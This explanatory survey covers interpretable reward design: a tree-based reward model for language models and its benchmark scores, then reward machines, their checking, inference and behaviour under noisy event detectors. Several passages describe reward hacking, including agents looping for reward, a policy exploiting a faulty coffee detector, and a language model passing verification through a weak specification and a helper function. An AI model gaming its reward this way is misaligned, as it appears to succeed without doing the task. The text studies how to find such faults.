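To score new text, Li needed predicted ratings instead of human ones. The larger of the two reward models starts from Skywork's 27-billion-parameter scalar reward model. Li replaced its output with five linear heads, one for each HelpSteer2 attribute, and trained only these heads, much as Wang and colleagues did for ArmoRM. A tree three tests deep then uses the differences between two responses' predicted ratings to predict which one a human would prefer.

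A person can follow this last step by hand, but the tests are less clear than they look. The root checks for differences in helpfulness of about 0.03. HelpSteer2's annotators could give only whole numbers from 0 to 4, so even if Li rescaled the ratings to run from 0 to 1, the threshold is about an eighth of one step. No annotator could confirm such a small difference by reading the two answers. The difference comes from a 27-billion-parameter network, and the tree doesn't show how the network arrived at it.

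The digit trees have the opposite weakness, since their tests have no names, while Li's have familiar ones. But the digit trees' reward depends only on the filters, so a patient reader can see everything that affects it. With Li's tests, almost all of the computation happens before the tree begins.

Li's tree also compares pairs of responses without scoring each one, so strictly speaking it isn't a reward function, and its preferences can be circular. This can happen, for example, if a tree prefers the more helpful response when helpfulness differs by more than 0.5, and otherwise the more correct one.

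| Response | Helpfulness | Correctness |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| B | 2.6 | 2.0 |
| C | 2.2 | 3.0 |

B beats A and C beats B because the winner in each pair is more correct and the gap in helpfulness is only 0.4. But A beats C because A is more helpful by 0.8. No three reward numbers can produce this ranking. Best-of-n selection would need a rule for breaking such cycles. Reinforcement learning would need a way to turn comparisons into scores, such as comparing every response with the same reference answer. Li describes neither and does not report training a policy.

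### Accuracy on old and new tests

The 27-billion-parameter tree model scored 95.4 on RewardBench, the highest at the time, compared with 94.3 for its Skywork base. An 8-billion-parameter version built on Llama scored 94.5, compared with 93.1 for its base. Adding readable parts did not lower the score, but the tree may not have caused the gain. Both tree models also learned from HelpSteer2's human ratings and preferences, and Li did not test a simple weighted sum of the same five predicted ratings.

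The gain is also small, and it was measured on *RewardBench*, which is no longer informative. Stanford's AIMS lab, which tracks benchmarks, now lists *RewardBench* as saturated, meaning that top scores are too high to separate good models. The lab does not list the harder successor by Malik and colleagues as saturated. An 8-billion-parameter scalar model in *Skywork-Reward-V2* has since scored 97.8 on *RewardBench*.

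How the tree models would do on newer tests is unknown. They do not appear in the comparison of open reward models in *Skywork-Reward-V2* or among the top models listed by Malik and colleagues. The closest relative with published scores is the larger version of Dorka's QRM. It has the same Skywork base and the same five attributes, but combines them with a gating network instead of a tree. *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports these scores:

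| Test | Skywork base | QRM on the same base |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 94.3 | 94.4 |
| RewardBench 2 | 75.3 | 76.7 |
| RM-Bench | 67.6 | 65.9 |
| JudgeBench | 66.5 | 57.5 |
| PPE, human preferences | 63.6 | 52.3 |
| PPE, correctness | 61.9 | 54.8 |
| RMB | 69.4 | 53.4 |

QRM matched its base on both versions of RewardBench but fell behind on the other tests, by as much as 16 points. The cause may be a problem specific to this larger QRM rather than the use of named attributes, because an 8-billion-parameter QRM averaged 69.5 over the seven tests, close to the 70.1 of a Skywork model of the same size. Even so, Li's models could also fall behind on the other tests.

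Their Skywork base model was right on only 42.1% of RM-Bench's hard pairs, where the worse answer has the more impressive style, which is worse than guessing. Li's heads use the same internal state as the original scalar head, so they may share its bias toward style. But the separate verbosity rating might let the tree discount padding. Running the released models on those pairs would show whether the tree corrects this bias.

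Li's page still lists the full technical report as coming soon, and *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (2025) cites the blog post instead. Other researchers do not seem to have adopted tree-structured rewards for text. The closest recent work is *Explainable Preference Learning* (Leenders, Quadt and colleagues, 2025), which uses a decision tree to model preferences in Bayesian optimisation, a way of searching for the best option with few trials.

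## Reward machines: how they work and how to read them

A reward tree can reward a robot for fetching coffee and then delivering it only if one of the tree's features records whether the robot has the coffee. A reward machine stores this kind of information in its own state. In *Reward Machines*, Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020) simplify a definition they published in 2018. Later papers build on the 2020 version.

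The main example is a robot in an office building laid out as a grid. The robot should pick up coffee and take it to the office without stepping on the decorations, which would break.

### The parts of a reward machine

A reward machine is a finite-state machine, so at any moment it is in one state from a fixed list. Its designer supplies four things:

- a finite set of states U, including a start state u₀
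- a set of terminal states F, which end the episode
- a transition function δ_u, which gives the next state for each current state and set of events
- a reward function δ_r, which gives the reward for each current state and set of events

A separate labelling function L detects the events, such as "the robot is at the coffee machine". When the robot takes action a and the environment moves from state s to state s′, the machine, currently in state u, updates in three steps:

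σ = L(s, a, s′)

u′ = δ_u(u, σ)

reward = δ_r(u, σ)

Here σ is the set of events that have just happened, and u′ is the machine's next state. Toro Icarte and colleagues call this a simple reward machine because its rewards are plain numbers. In the general version, each machine state has its own reward function of s, a and s′, which could include a small penalty for using force. A general machine with only one state can therefore express any ordinary reward function.

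The coffee task needs two states and an end:

| Machine state | Events | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| u₀ (no coffee yet) | Decoration | End | 0 |
| u₀ | Coffee, no decoration | u₁ | 0 |
| u₀ | Neither | u₀ | 0 |
| u₁ (has coffee) | Decoration | End | 0 |
| u₁ | Office, no decoration | End | 1 |
| u₁ | Neither | u₁ | 0 |

These six rows are the whole reward, and a person can check them one at a time. A program can also check that exactly one row applies in every situation. Three events give eight possible sets of events, so with two states the program checks 16 combinations. If the delivery row left out "no decoration", a decoration in the office would match two rows with different rewards, and the check would find the conflict.

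Some definitions use separate final states for success and failure. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) gives each machine an accepting state and a rejecting state, and makes rewards depend only on the states before and after a transition. Under that definition, the coffee machine would need both final states, because a delivery and a breakage both lead out of u₁ but give different rewards.

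### Why history stops being a problem

Suppose the robot passes through the office before it has found the coffee:

| Step | Events | Machine state before | Machine state after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | u₀ | u₀ | 0 |
| 2 | Office | u₀ | u₀ | 0 |
| 3 | None | u₀ | u₀ | 0 |
| 4 | Coffee | u₀ | u₁ | 0 |
| 5 | None | u₁ | u₁ | 0 |
| 6 | Office | u₁ | End | 1 |

With a discount factor of 0.9, the return is 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. The robot may make the same move through the same door in steps 2 and 6, but its reward is 0 the first time and 1 the second.

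The difference disappears if the learning algorithm treats the robot's position and the machine's state as a single state. Entering the office then always gives a reward of 0 in u₀ and 1 in u₁. This makes the reward Markovian, meaning it depends only on the current combined state, the action and the result. A building with 100 squares and a machine with two states give 200 combined states. Toro Icarte and colleagues show that any policy has the same expected return in this larger problem as it does with the machine, so every standard reinforcement-learning algorithm still works.

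### A fault that a graph search can find

If an engineer makes a mistake in the table, so that the machine returns to u₁ after a delivery instead of ending the episode, the robot can step out of the office and back in to receive a reward of 1 each time without fetching more coffee. A reward of 1 every second step gives a return of about 5.26, counted from the first delivery, while the engineer intended a single reward of 1.

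A program can find this mistake before training. It treats each row of the table as an arrow between states and follows the arrows from u₀ to list every state the machine can reach. For each arrow with a positive reward, it then checks whether any path leads from the end of the arrow back to its start. The faulty delivery arrow starts and ends at u₁, so it forms a cycle with a total reward of 1. The correct machine has no such cycle, because its only arrow with a positive reward leads to the terminal state.

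If the machine also has penalties, the program must add up the rewards around each cycle. The Bellman-Ford algorithm, a standard method for finding shortest paths, can do this in time proportional to the number of states times the number of arrows. Checking a machine with 100 states and 1,000 arrows would take about 100,000 simple operations.

A cycle that gives reward is sometimes correct. If the robot is supposed to keep delivering coffee all day, the delivery arrow should lead back to u₀, and the cycle from u₀ to u₁ and back correctly gives a reward of 1 per cup. The engineer then has to state which event justifies a reward, in this case a new cup of coffee. The program lists the reachable states, removes every arrow that requires the coffee event and searches again for cycles that give reward. The correct machine has none left, but the faulty one still has the arrow from u₁ to itself.

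With discounting, a cycle can yield a positive return even if its rewards sum to zero. For example, if a two-step cycle gives a reward of 1 and then −1, an agent that repeats it forever at a discount factor of 0.9 earns a return of about 0.53, because each positive reward comes before the matching negative one. To detect this, the program can calculate the highest discounted return available from each machine state, assuming the agent can trigger any events it likes. From u₀, that return is 0.9 for the correct single-delivery machine and 9 for the faulty one.

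That assumption also causes false alarms, since a cycle may depend on events that can't happen in the actual building. And the search misses anything the events leave out. If the robot can spill the coffee but no event records a spill, the machine will reward the robot for delivering an empty cup, and its graph will show no flaw. Toro Icarte and colleagues acknowledge that reward machines don't generally solve the problem of a designer who forgets to penalise something.

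The planted fault resembles a common loophole described in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021), in which an agent moves in circles to collect a reward for progress and never reaches its goal. Designers usually find such loopholes by watching the agent. The paper found no blatant cases in published work on self-driving, perhaps because designers had already adjusted those rewards by trial and error.

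### How an agent can use the machine

Toro Icarte and colleagues designed reward machines mainly to speed up learning. An ordinary agent can only query its reward function one step at a time, but an agent with access to the machine can work out what it would have earned in other situations.

In step 2 of the trace, the robot enters the office without coffee and gets no reward. With ordinary learning, the agent learns only that going to the office doesn't help in u₀. But it can also use the table to work out what would have happened in u₁, where the same move earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode. Adding this counterfactual experience to its training data lets the agent learn how to reach the office before it has ever carried coffee. The method creates one such experience for each machine state after every action. These extra experiences are accurate because the robot's movement doesn't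 depend on the machine's state. When the agent stores its estimates in a table, the method still converges to an optimal policy if the agent tries every action in every combined state often enough.

The agent can instead learn a separate policy for each transition between machine states, such as one for getting coffee and one for reaching the office, with a higher-level policy that chooses among them. Each policy is easy to interpret because it handles only one subtask. But each is trained to finish its subtask as fast as possible, which can make the overall result worse. Suppose one coffee machine is 3 steps from the agent and 10 from the office, and another is 5 steps from the agent and 4 from the office. The coffee policy goes to the nearer machine, so the whole trip takes 13 steps instead of 9.

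A third method, automatic reward shaping, adds small rewards along the way, so that the agent doesn't have to complete the whole task before it learns anything. It assigns each machine state a potential Φ and adds a bonus to every step:

bonus = γ · Φ(next state) − Φ(current state)

Toro Icarte and colleagues set Φ for each state to the negative of the highest return available from it, and to 0 at the end. For the coffee machine, this gives −0.9 for u₀ and −1 for u₁. The robot then receives a reward of 0.09 for each uneventful step before it has coffee and 0.10 for each one afterwards.

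Shaping adds a bonus of 0.9 for breaking a decoration in u₀ and 1.0 in u₁. This doesn't change which policy is best, because the discounted bonuses add up to 0.9 in every episode that ends, however it ends. A robot that breaks a decoration on its first step gets 0.9 in total, while the robot in the trace gets 0.9 + 0.59 = 1.49. But someone who read only the shaped rewards would conclude that the designer wanted decorations broken. The search for cycles with positive reward would also flag waiting in u₀, which now gives 0.09 per step. People should therefore read and check the machine before shaping.

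### What the experiments measured

Toro Icarte and colleagues compared these methods with a baseline that received the same rewards and could see the machine's state, but did not use the machine's structure. The experiments therefore measure how much that structure helps the learning algorithm. They don't compare readable rewards with unreadable ones.

In the office building, with four tasks and 60 runs, counterfactual experience quickly led to optimal behaviour and clearly beat the baseline. Learning separate policies was faster at first but led to worse solutions. The differences were larger in a grid world modelled on Minecraft, where the agent gathers materials and makes objects, because rewards were rarer there. Shaping helped both the baseline and counterfactual experience in these two grid worlds, but not in tasks with continuous positions and speeds.

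The hardest tests used HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot with six joints. In one task, the robot earned a reward of 1,000 for each lap between two points and had 1,000 time steps. It finished about 9 laps per episode with counterfactual experience and about 6 with separate policies. The separate policies ran at full speed to each turning point and overshot it, while the single policy learned with counterfactual experience to brake. The baseline did no better than random behaviour even after 30 million steps, which took over three days.

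A second HalfCheetah task reversed the result. The robot had to run past a series of markers and received a reward only at the last one. With separate policies, it reached it in under 90 steps. Counterfactual experience was unreliable and took 120 steps in some runs, because imagining a different machine state rarely produced a reward.

Both methods usually need more computation for the same number of steps:

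| Task | Baseline | Counterfactual experience | Separate policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office, one task | 2.5 seconds | 11.9 seconds | 16.1 seconds |
| Minecraft-like world, ten tasks | 1.3 minutes | 49.2 minutes | 62.4 minutes |
| Touching coloured balls in order, ten tasks | 3.1 hours | 23.4 hours | 37.1 hours |
| HalfCheetah laps | 7.7 hours | 6.4 hours | 5.2 hours |

They are most useful, then, when trying things in the environment is expensive and computation is cheap, as with a physical robot.

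### What a machine can and cannot express

A reward machine can distinguish between histories only if a fixed amount of memory is enough to tell them apart. Formally, the histories it rewards must form regular languages, the sets of sequences that regular expressions can describe. This covers sequences, loops, conditions, safety rules and subtasks that can be done in any order. For example, a robot that must deliver coffee and mail, and can collect them in either order, needs four states: having neither, only coffee, only mail, or both.

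A reward machine can count only up to a fixed limit. Suppose a robot should be rewarded once it has delivered exactly as many cups of coffee as people had ordered. A machine could handle up to 50 orders with a separate state for each number of cups left to deliver, but a 51st order would need another state. Such a machine would also be tedious to read, because dozens of its states would differ only in the number of cups left.

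*Counting Reward Automata* (Bester, Rosman and colleagues, 2023) adds counters to solve this. A transition can raise or lower a counter and can depend on whether the counter is zero. The coffee orders then need only two states, one for taking orders and one for delivering, with a counter that goes up with each order and down with each delivery. Any reward machine can be rewritten in this form with the same number of states and transitions. *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language* (2025) uses a language designed for monitoring programs as they run for the same purpose.

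Their example has two states and one counter. They write that one of its transitions gives a reward of one, but the label on that transition is zero. The label is evidently right, because the task isn't finished at that point. The slip is harmless, and a reader can catch it because the reward is written on the transition.

Counters make analysis much harder. An automaton with two counters can simulate any computer program, so no algorithm can determine for every such automaton whether it will ever reach a given state. This rules out a general search for cycles that yield reward. Bester and colleagues avoid the problem in practice by limiting episode length, which also limits the counters. But an automaton with two states and two counters that each range from 0 to 1,000 still has about two million configurations. A program could search them all, but a person reading the two-state diagram no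 longer sees everything the automaton can do.

### Relation to temporal logic

Engineers can also specify a task in linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events, and have a program translate it into a reward machine. The coffee task becomes G ¬decoration ∧ F(coffee ∧ X F office), where G means "always", F "eventually", X "at the next step", ¬ "not" and ∧ "and". This means that the robot never steps on a decoration, and at some point it gets coffee and later reaches the office. The machine's states record how much of the formula remains to be satisfied. In u₀ the robot still has to get coffee and reach the office, and in u₁ it only has to reach the office. The formula determines only whether a run succeeds, so the engineer still has to choose the reward for success. The formula is shorter than the table, but people often misread such formulas, and the table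 lets them follow a run step by step. Temporal logic can also describe behaviour that never ends, but such formulas are harder to translate. The general method in *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives via Optimality-Preserving Translation* (2024) can produce a machine exponentially larger than its input.

### Errors that people have found by checking

Most papers on reward machines measure how fast agents learn, so there are few published cases of someone checking a machine and finding a mistake. The clearest is in *MOVEMO*, by Mallozzi, Pardo and colleagues, who wrote the reward for a simulated racing car as six state machines with 21 states in total. The machines cover goals such as staying in the middle of the road, driving at 100 km/h and avoiding damage, and the software combines their rewards into one number.

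They then used UPPAAL, a model checker, which searches all the reachable states of a system for violations of a stated rule. If a rule fails, UPPAAL shows a case that breaks it. One rule required a negative speed reward whenever the car was more than 10 km/h too slow on a straight road. Mallozzi and colleagues report that these checks helped them fix mistakes in the reward before training. They had not planted these mistakes, but they don't say what they were, and they did not train a policy on the uncorrected reward for comparison.

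They did compare the finished reward with another hand-written one. On an empty track, the car trained with the finished reward learned to complete 20 laps in 2.1 hours, compared with 3.4 for the other, and spent 84% of its time in the middle of the road, compared with 61%. With other cars on the track, it stayed in the middle more often but got stuck more, 37% of the time compared with 30%. The two rewards differ in many ways, so these results don't isolate the benefit of checking.

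The rules can also be wrong. Mallozzi and colleagues describe a rule that an undamaged car in the middle of a straight road, within 10 km/h of its target speed, must get a positive total reward. But their formula applies only when the speed error is under 10 and the car is more than 10 km/h below its target. If the speed error is the gap between the two speeds, no car can meet both conditions, so a model checker would report that the rule holds whatever the reward is. The formula may only contain a misprint.

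*Model Checking for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (Gu, 2024) proposes similar checks, motivated by the example of a car whose path is permanently blocked. If the penalty is 1 for each second of waiting and 100 for a collision, a car that expects to wait more than 100 seconds gets a higher total reward by crashing. Gu therefore suggests requiring the weighted sum of the safety, comfort and progress rewards to be zero or less whenever the car is dangerously close to an obstacle, so that good progress can't make up for danger.

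Gu's example automaton, as described, seems to break that rule. In normal driving, all three rewards rise by 1 per unit of time, and near an obstacle only the safety reward falls, by 1 per unit. After 30 units of normal driving, the equally weighted rewards total 90, so the total stays positive until the car has spent 90 units near an obstacle. In the text, a collision also divides the safety reward by 100, which would raise a reward of −50 to −0.5, but in the diagram it subtracts 100. A reader can find both problems from one four-state diagram and a paragraph of explanation.

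To demonstrate checking before training, Gu deliberately introduced a fault in the sensors rather than in the reward. Gu made the sensor readings less precise in one test and less frequent in another. In both tests, the simulated car came too close to an obstacle, even under a controller that was supposed to guarantee safety. With precise and frequent readings, the car kept a safe distance in all 100 simulated runs, and Gu used those settings for the later training.

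Checking has also exposed an error that nobody had planted, in an early method by Sadigh and colleagues for translating temporal logic specifications into rewards. *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2018) presents a small grid world in which the method fails. The task was to reach one of two regions and stay there forever while avoiding a forbidden event. Some strategy achieves this with certainty, but the strategies that earn the highest average reward do not. The 2024 translation corrects the error in theory, because a strategy that is optimal for its reward is also optimal for the original specification.

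*ARM-FM* (2025) uses language models to write reward machines. It also instructs a language model to check them for missing events, failures with penalties that are too small, and rewards large enough to invite reward hacking. This check is less formal than a graph search and offers no guarantee, but it might notice that a machine has no event for spilled coffee, which a graph search can't do.

A formal specification can be precise and still require too little. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes training in which a language model wrote programs and earned reward when a verifier proved that they met their specifications. For one packing problem, the specification required only that the answer not be negative, so a program could pass without solving the problem. Another specification included a helper function that calculated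 the answer, which the model could call. These specifications were not reward machines, and nobody had planted the faults. The verifier worked correctly in both cases, and the researchers found the faults when they inspected the model's programs.

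## Where reward machines come from, and what happens when event detectors err

An engineer who writes a reward machine by hand, like the one for fetching coffee, has to know the task well enough to list its stages. Software can also infer a machine from records of past episodes, and a language model can write one from a description in plain English. The states of a hand-written machine mean what its author intended, and a language model can describe each state it writes. An inferred machine has only numbered states, so a reader has to work out what each one means from the arrows between them.

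All of these machines depend on a labelling function to detect events, so a detection error can make a correct machine give the wrong reward.

### Inferring the smallest machine

Suppose a program has the events and rewards from two episodes of the coffee task:

| Trace | Events | Rewards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Office | 0 |
| 2 | Coffee, office | 0, 1 |

A machine with one state can't reproduce both traces, because it would have to give both 0 and 1 for reaching the office. Coffee must therefore lead to a second state. Two states are enough, but the traces don't determine where the machine should go after a delivery. It could return to the first state, or it could stay in the second and reward every later visit to the office. A third trace of coffee, office, office with rewards of 0, 1 and 0 would rule out staying in the second state.

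Many inference methods look for the smallest machine that reproduces every trace. They use a solver to check whether any machine with a given number of states fits, and add a state if none does. This preference for small machines matters a lot for readability. *Active Finite Reward Automaton Inference and Reinforcement Learning Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2020) proves that a finite reward automaton (a reward machine with finitely many reward values) can reproduce any history-dependent reward with finitely many values if episode length is limited. But the machine in the proof has a separate state for each step of each possible episode, which makes it too large for anyone to read.

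### Asking for the missing evidence

Xu and colleagues adapt L*, an algorithm that learns an automaton by putting questions to a teacher, so the agent doesn't have to wait for a useful third trace to turn up. The learner can ask whether a particular sequence of events and rewards is correct (a membership query) or whether the whole current machine is correct (an equivalence query). In their method, the agent finds the answers by acting in the environment.

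L* keeps a table of histories and possible continuations. It treats two histories as the same state if every continuation tested so far gives the same answers for both. In the coffee task, the continuation "office" separates an empty history from one with coffee. If two histories share a state but the same next event leads to different answers, L* adds a continuation that separates them.

To answer a membership query, the method builds a temporary machine that gives a reward of 1 each time the next event in the sequence occurs, and trains the agent on it. If the agent hasn't produced the sequence after 500 episodes, the method records the answer as no, and corrects it if the sequence turns up later. For an equivalence query, the agent trains with the current machine until the environment gives a reward that the machine doesn't predict. The method then uses that episode as a counterexample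 to revise the table.

In an office grid task that required visiting four places in order, the agent learned an optimal policy in about 200,000 steps. Three other methods still had not learned one when training ended at a million steps. On the hardest office task, the method took about 4.0 million steps and the best alternative about 4.5 million. The paper's introduction describes the method's smallest advantage as converging "88.8% faster", but these figures amount to about 11% fewer steps. The 88.8% seems to be the ratio of the two step counts.

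Xu and colleagues also prove that the method eventually finds a correct machine if episodes last at least 2^(m+1) × (n + 1) − 1 steps, where m is the number of environment states and n the number of machine states. For a grid of 108 squares and a machine with four states, that is about 3 × 10³³ steps. Their office episodes lasted 200 to 800 steps, so the proof doesn't cover those experiments.

### Would a person draw the same machine?

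Even that proof guarantees a match only on sequences that can happen in the environment. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* gives an example of a building where the robot can reach the office only by passing the coffee machine. Every episode that reaches the office then includes coffee, so the smallest reward machine rewards reaching the office and leaves out the coffee step. It gives the right rewards in that building, but if someone opened a second door to the office, it would also reward a robot that arrived without coffee. A person who knew the purpose of the task would have included the coffee step anyway.

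Inferring a machine from demonstrations can lead to the opposite mistake, including a step that the task doesn't need. *Reward Learning using Structural Motifs in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Saqur, Garg and Rudzicz, 2022) starts from recordings of an expert, without any rewards. It searches for a machine whose states best narrow down which events come next, then fits a reward for each event in each state.

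For the task of delivering both coffee and mail, the correct machine has four states, but theirs had six. From the diagram, they found that the first arrow out of the start state corresponded to visiting a location called D. The expert happened to pass through D on the way to the coffee, which presumably helped to predict what came next. They had not planted this fault and did not correct it, but the trained policy still solved the task. On a map where D was out of the way, the same machine might encourage a detour. Demonstrations alone can't show that D is unnecessary unless some of them avoid it, but an agent that can make queries could try the task without D.

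Saqur and colleagues' method learned four multi-step office tasks on which two standard methods failed. With a simulated robot arm, it learned three tasks but not the fourth, whose correct reward machine has seven states. Saqur and colleagues suspect that the search settled on a wrong machine.

### Machines written by language models

A language model can use general knowledge that traces don't contain, such as the fact that a locked door needs a key. In *ARM-FM*, GPT-4o receives a task description and a picture of the environment. It writes the reward machine, along with Python code that detects each event and a short instruction for each state, such as "pick up a blue key". A second model criticises the draft, the first revises it, and a person can approve the result or ask for changes. The policy also receives a numerical version of the current instruction, which lets it reuse what it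 has learned when a new task includes a similar step.

The team tested this on grid puzzles in which an agent has to find keys, move obstacles and open doors. On the three hardest puzzles, the agent earned nearly the maximum reward. An ordinary agent, an agent with a bonus for curiosity and a language model that chose the actions directly all made no progress. In a Minecraft-like world, an agent with a generated machine consistently gathered wood, stone and iron and then mined a diamond, while the same algorithm without the machine made very little progress. Success rates on simulated robot-arm tasks also rose in most cases. These results are averages over three runs.

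The generated machines were evidently good enough to train on, but the comparisons don't show that they were as good as hand-written ones. The other agents received a reward only at the end of the task, so any sensible set of intermediate rewards would have helped. The agent trained with a generated machine also kept the environment's own reward, which limits the damage a faulty machine can do.

The team measured errors more directly by having open models of different sizes write machines for 1,000 tasks. Another model, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen, judged whether each machine and its detector code were correct. Larger models did better, and Qwen3-32B was among the best, though a Qwen judge may be biased towards the style of its own family. Mistral-Small was better at writing valid machines than correct detector code. Errors in detector code are easy to miss because they don't show up in the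 machine's diagram.

The team says that people can improve the generated machines but aren't strictly necessary. A person who does check them should read the code as well as the diagram. Parac and Ardon (2026) point out in *RM-VLM* that such detectors rely on the environment's source code, and that a robot with a camera has no equivalent. The robot's detector for "has coffee" will probably be a neural network, so there would be no comparable code to read.

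### What one false event does

In an ordinary reward function, a detector error affects the reward for one step, but in a reward machine the error carries over into later steps because it changes the machine's state. Suppose the robot has no coffee, but the detector reports that it does. The machine moves to the state for having coffee, and no arrow leads back. If the robot then walks into the office empty-handed, it gets a reward of 1 and the episode ends.

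A missed event does less damage in this task. If the detector fails to detect the coffee, the reward machine stays in its first state and the robot gets no reward for the delivery, but it can return to the coffee machine and try again.

Small error rates add up over an episode. If a detector gives a false alarm on 1% of steps, the chance of at least one false alarm in 100 steps is 63%.

Random errors mostly make learning harder, but a policy can exploit systematic ones. Suppose the detector mistakes a poster of a coffee cup for real coffee. The poster is 2 steps from the robot and the coffee machine is 6 steps away, and each is 3 steps from the office. With a discount factor of 0.9, going via the poster gives a return of 0.9⁴, or about 0.66, while fetching real coffee gives 0.9⁸, or about 0.43. Training will favour the poster, even though every arrow in the reward machine is correct. Someone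 would have to check when the detector reports coffee, or watch the policy, to find this fault.

### Learning a machine from unreliable events

Detector errors also make inferred reward machines less accurate, because a method that must reproduce every trace will add states to explain false events. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* presents Prob-IRM, a method designed to handle such errors.

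Its noise model gives each event a sensor with two known rates: how often it detects the event when the event happens, and how often it stays silent when the event doesn't happen. Bayes' rule turns each reading into a probability. Suppose 2 of the 108 squares in an office have coffee machines and the sensor is right 99% of the time in both cases. When it reports coffee, the probability that the robot is really at a coffee machine is

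0.99 × (2/108) / (0.99 × (2/108) + 0.01 × (106/108)) ≈ 0.65

This is much lower than 0.99 because the 106 other squares produce about one false alarm for every two correct detections. The model also assumes that sensor errors are independent and that the agent always knows whether an episode has ended in success or failure. Knowing the outcome helps a lot because it gives the inference a reliable label for every trace.

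To learn a machine, Prob-IRM samples ten definite versions of each uncertain trace. If coffee had a probability of 0.65 at some step, it appears there in about 65% of the samples. ILASP, a logic-based learning program, then searches for the machine that minimizes the combined total of its size and a penalty for each example it gets wrong. False events tend to produce rare examples with small penalties, so the program can ignore them. When the machine's predictions about how episodes end become too inaccurate, Prob-IRM infers a new one and restarts the policy.

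The penalty for size can also make the program leave out a real part of the task. In a constructed case, visiting either A or B completes the task, and the program has one example of each. The penalty is 5 for getting an example wrong and 6 for adding an arrow, so the machine with the lowest total penalty accepts A and ignores B. More visits to B can then make the program switch to a machine that accepts only B. In theory the program can keep switching between the two forever, though each switch takes more episodes than the last.

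The team found another fault by reading the machines from one experiment. Prob-IRM normally gives more weight to rarer kinds of example, such as successes. When the team turned this weighting off in the coffee task, the first machines inferred contained only the rule against stepping on decorations, because an untrained robot steps on them far more often than it delivers coffee. With the weighting on, the robot learned faster and more consistently.

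### Acting without knowing the machine's state

While the policy acts, Prob-IRM keeps a probability for each machine state, which researchers call a belief. It updates the belief after every step:

new belief in u′ = Σ over u and σ of belief in u × P(σ), counting only cases where δ_u(u, σ) = u′

Here P(σ) is the probability of the set of events σ, given the sensor readings. If the robot starts without coffee and the sensor gives coffee a probability of 0.65, the belief becomes 0.35 for "no coffee" and 0.65 for "has coffee". The policy receives these numbers and the robot's position. The reward at each step is the increase in the probability of success minus the increase in the probability of failure.

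The team compared Prob-IRM with ISA, an earlier inference method that treats every sensor reading as true, and with a recurrent network, which has memory but no reward machine. They tested sensor confidence, the probability that a reported event is real, at 100%, 90% and 80%. Usually only the sensor for the first event in the task was noisy.

| Task | Prob-IRM | ISA | Recurrent network |
|---|---|---|---|
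| Deliver coffee | Solved at every level | Much worse with noise | Never reliable |
| Deliver coffee and mail | Solved at every level | Much worse with noise | Failed |
| Visit A, B, C and D in order | Solved at 100% and 90%, less reliable at 80% | Failed with noise | Failed |
| Touch red, green and blue balls in order | Solved at every level | Much worse with noise | Learned more slowly |
| Touch red, green, blue and cyan balls in order | Solved at every level | Failed even without noise | No progress |

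ISA failed on the last task because the team's training setup gave it many examples at once and it ran out of time, so the failure is weak evidence about the method itself. Prob-IRM generally performed about as well as an agent with a hand-written reward machine, but took longer to train.

For an event that is possible on only 2 of 108 squares, an 80% confidence level requires a sensor that is right about 99.5% of the time. Even so, performance began to fall when the robot had to visit four places and collapsed when it had to visit five. Each extra event lowers the chance of seeing a whole successful episode without an error, so the program has fewer clean examples to learn from.

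In one test, the inferred machine did better than the hand-written one. When all the sensors in the coffee task were noisy, the hand-written machine gradually built up a false probability of success and sometimes ended episodes early. This probability grew more slowly with the inferred machine. One likely reason is that the hand-written machine has an arrow straight from the start to success, in case coffee and the office share a square. A person might include this arrow for completeness, but when sensors are noisy, two simultaneous false alarms are enough to trigger it.

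The team also replaced the simulated sensors with trained classifiers. These averaged F1 scores of 0.94 for coffee, 0.72 for the office and 0.59 for decorations, where 1 is a perfect score. With these classifiers, neither the inferred machine nor the hand-written one led to optimal behaviour. Scores like these would be useful next to the arrows in a diagram of the machine, because they would show that the rule about decorations is much less dependable than the rule about coffee.

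### Better ways to track the state

The simplest alternative to a belief is a threshold, which treats an event as real if its probability is high enough. Unlike a belief, this requires choosing a cutoff. In the coffee task at 80% confidence, a threshold of 0.7 worked well, but a threshold of 0.9 rejected every event, so Prob-IRM could not learn a machine.

Prob-IRM has its own weakness because its belief update treats repeated readings as new evidence. If the robot stays on a square where the sensor gives coffee a probability of 0.65, the belief that it has coffee rises to 0.88 after a second reading and 0.96 after a third, although nothing has changed. The team reports that this made little practical difference in its experiments.

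A policy could still exploit it. Suppose the robot has coffee and finds a doorway that the detector gives a 0.3 probability of being the office. After two steps there, the probability of success is 1 − 0.7², or 0.51. Prob-IRM ends an episode once the combined probability of success and failure reaches 0.5, so the policy would collect a reward of about 0.51 without delivering anything. If the real office is far enough away, discounting gives the doorway a higher return than delivering the coffee.

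*Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* describes an earlier remedy by Andrew Li and colleagues, who trained a recurrent network to estimate the machine's state from the whole history of readings. The network can learn that repeated readings from one place add no new information. But the method needs perfect event labels during training, and it replaces a short formula with another neural network that people can't read.

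In *RM-VLM*, Parac and Ardon, who also worked on Prob-IRM, use a language model to write the machine and a vision-language model, which takes both images and text, to detect the events. The update keeps the same formula but also uses each detector's rates of correct detections and false alarms, and the probability of each event in each machine state. If a drawer is locked, for example, the probability that it is open is zero, so a false report of an open drawer has no effect.

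Parac and Ardon's update can also undo an earlier mistake. Prob-IRM moves probability only along the machine's arrows, so in the coffee task it never moves any back from "has coffee" to "no coffee". Parac and Ardon also weight each state by how likely the latest reading would be in that state. Suppose the belief in "has coffee" is 0.65, and the detector then reports no cup in the robot's hand. If the detector misses a real cup 10% of the time and correctly reports an empty hand 95% of the time, the belief falls to about 0.16.

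The reward at each step is the change in the total reward the agent has probably earned so far, so correcting the belief can take back a reward given in error. In tests of grid navigation, robotic manipulation and collecting objects in a 3D world, this approach succeeded more often than other methods that take their rewards from vision-language models.

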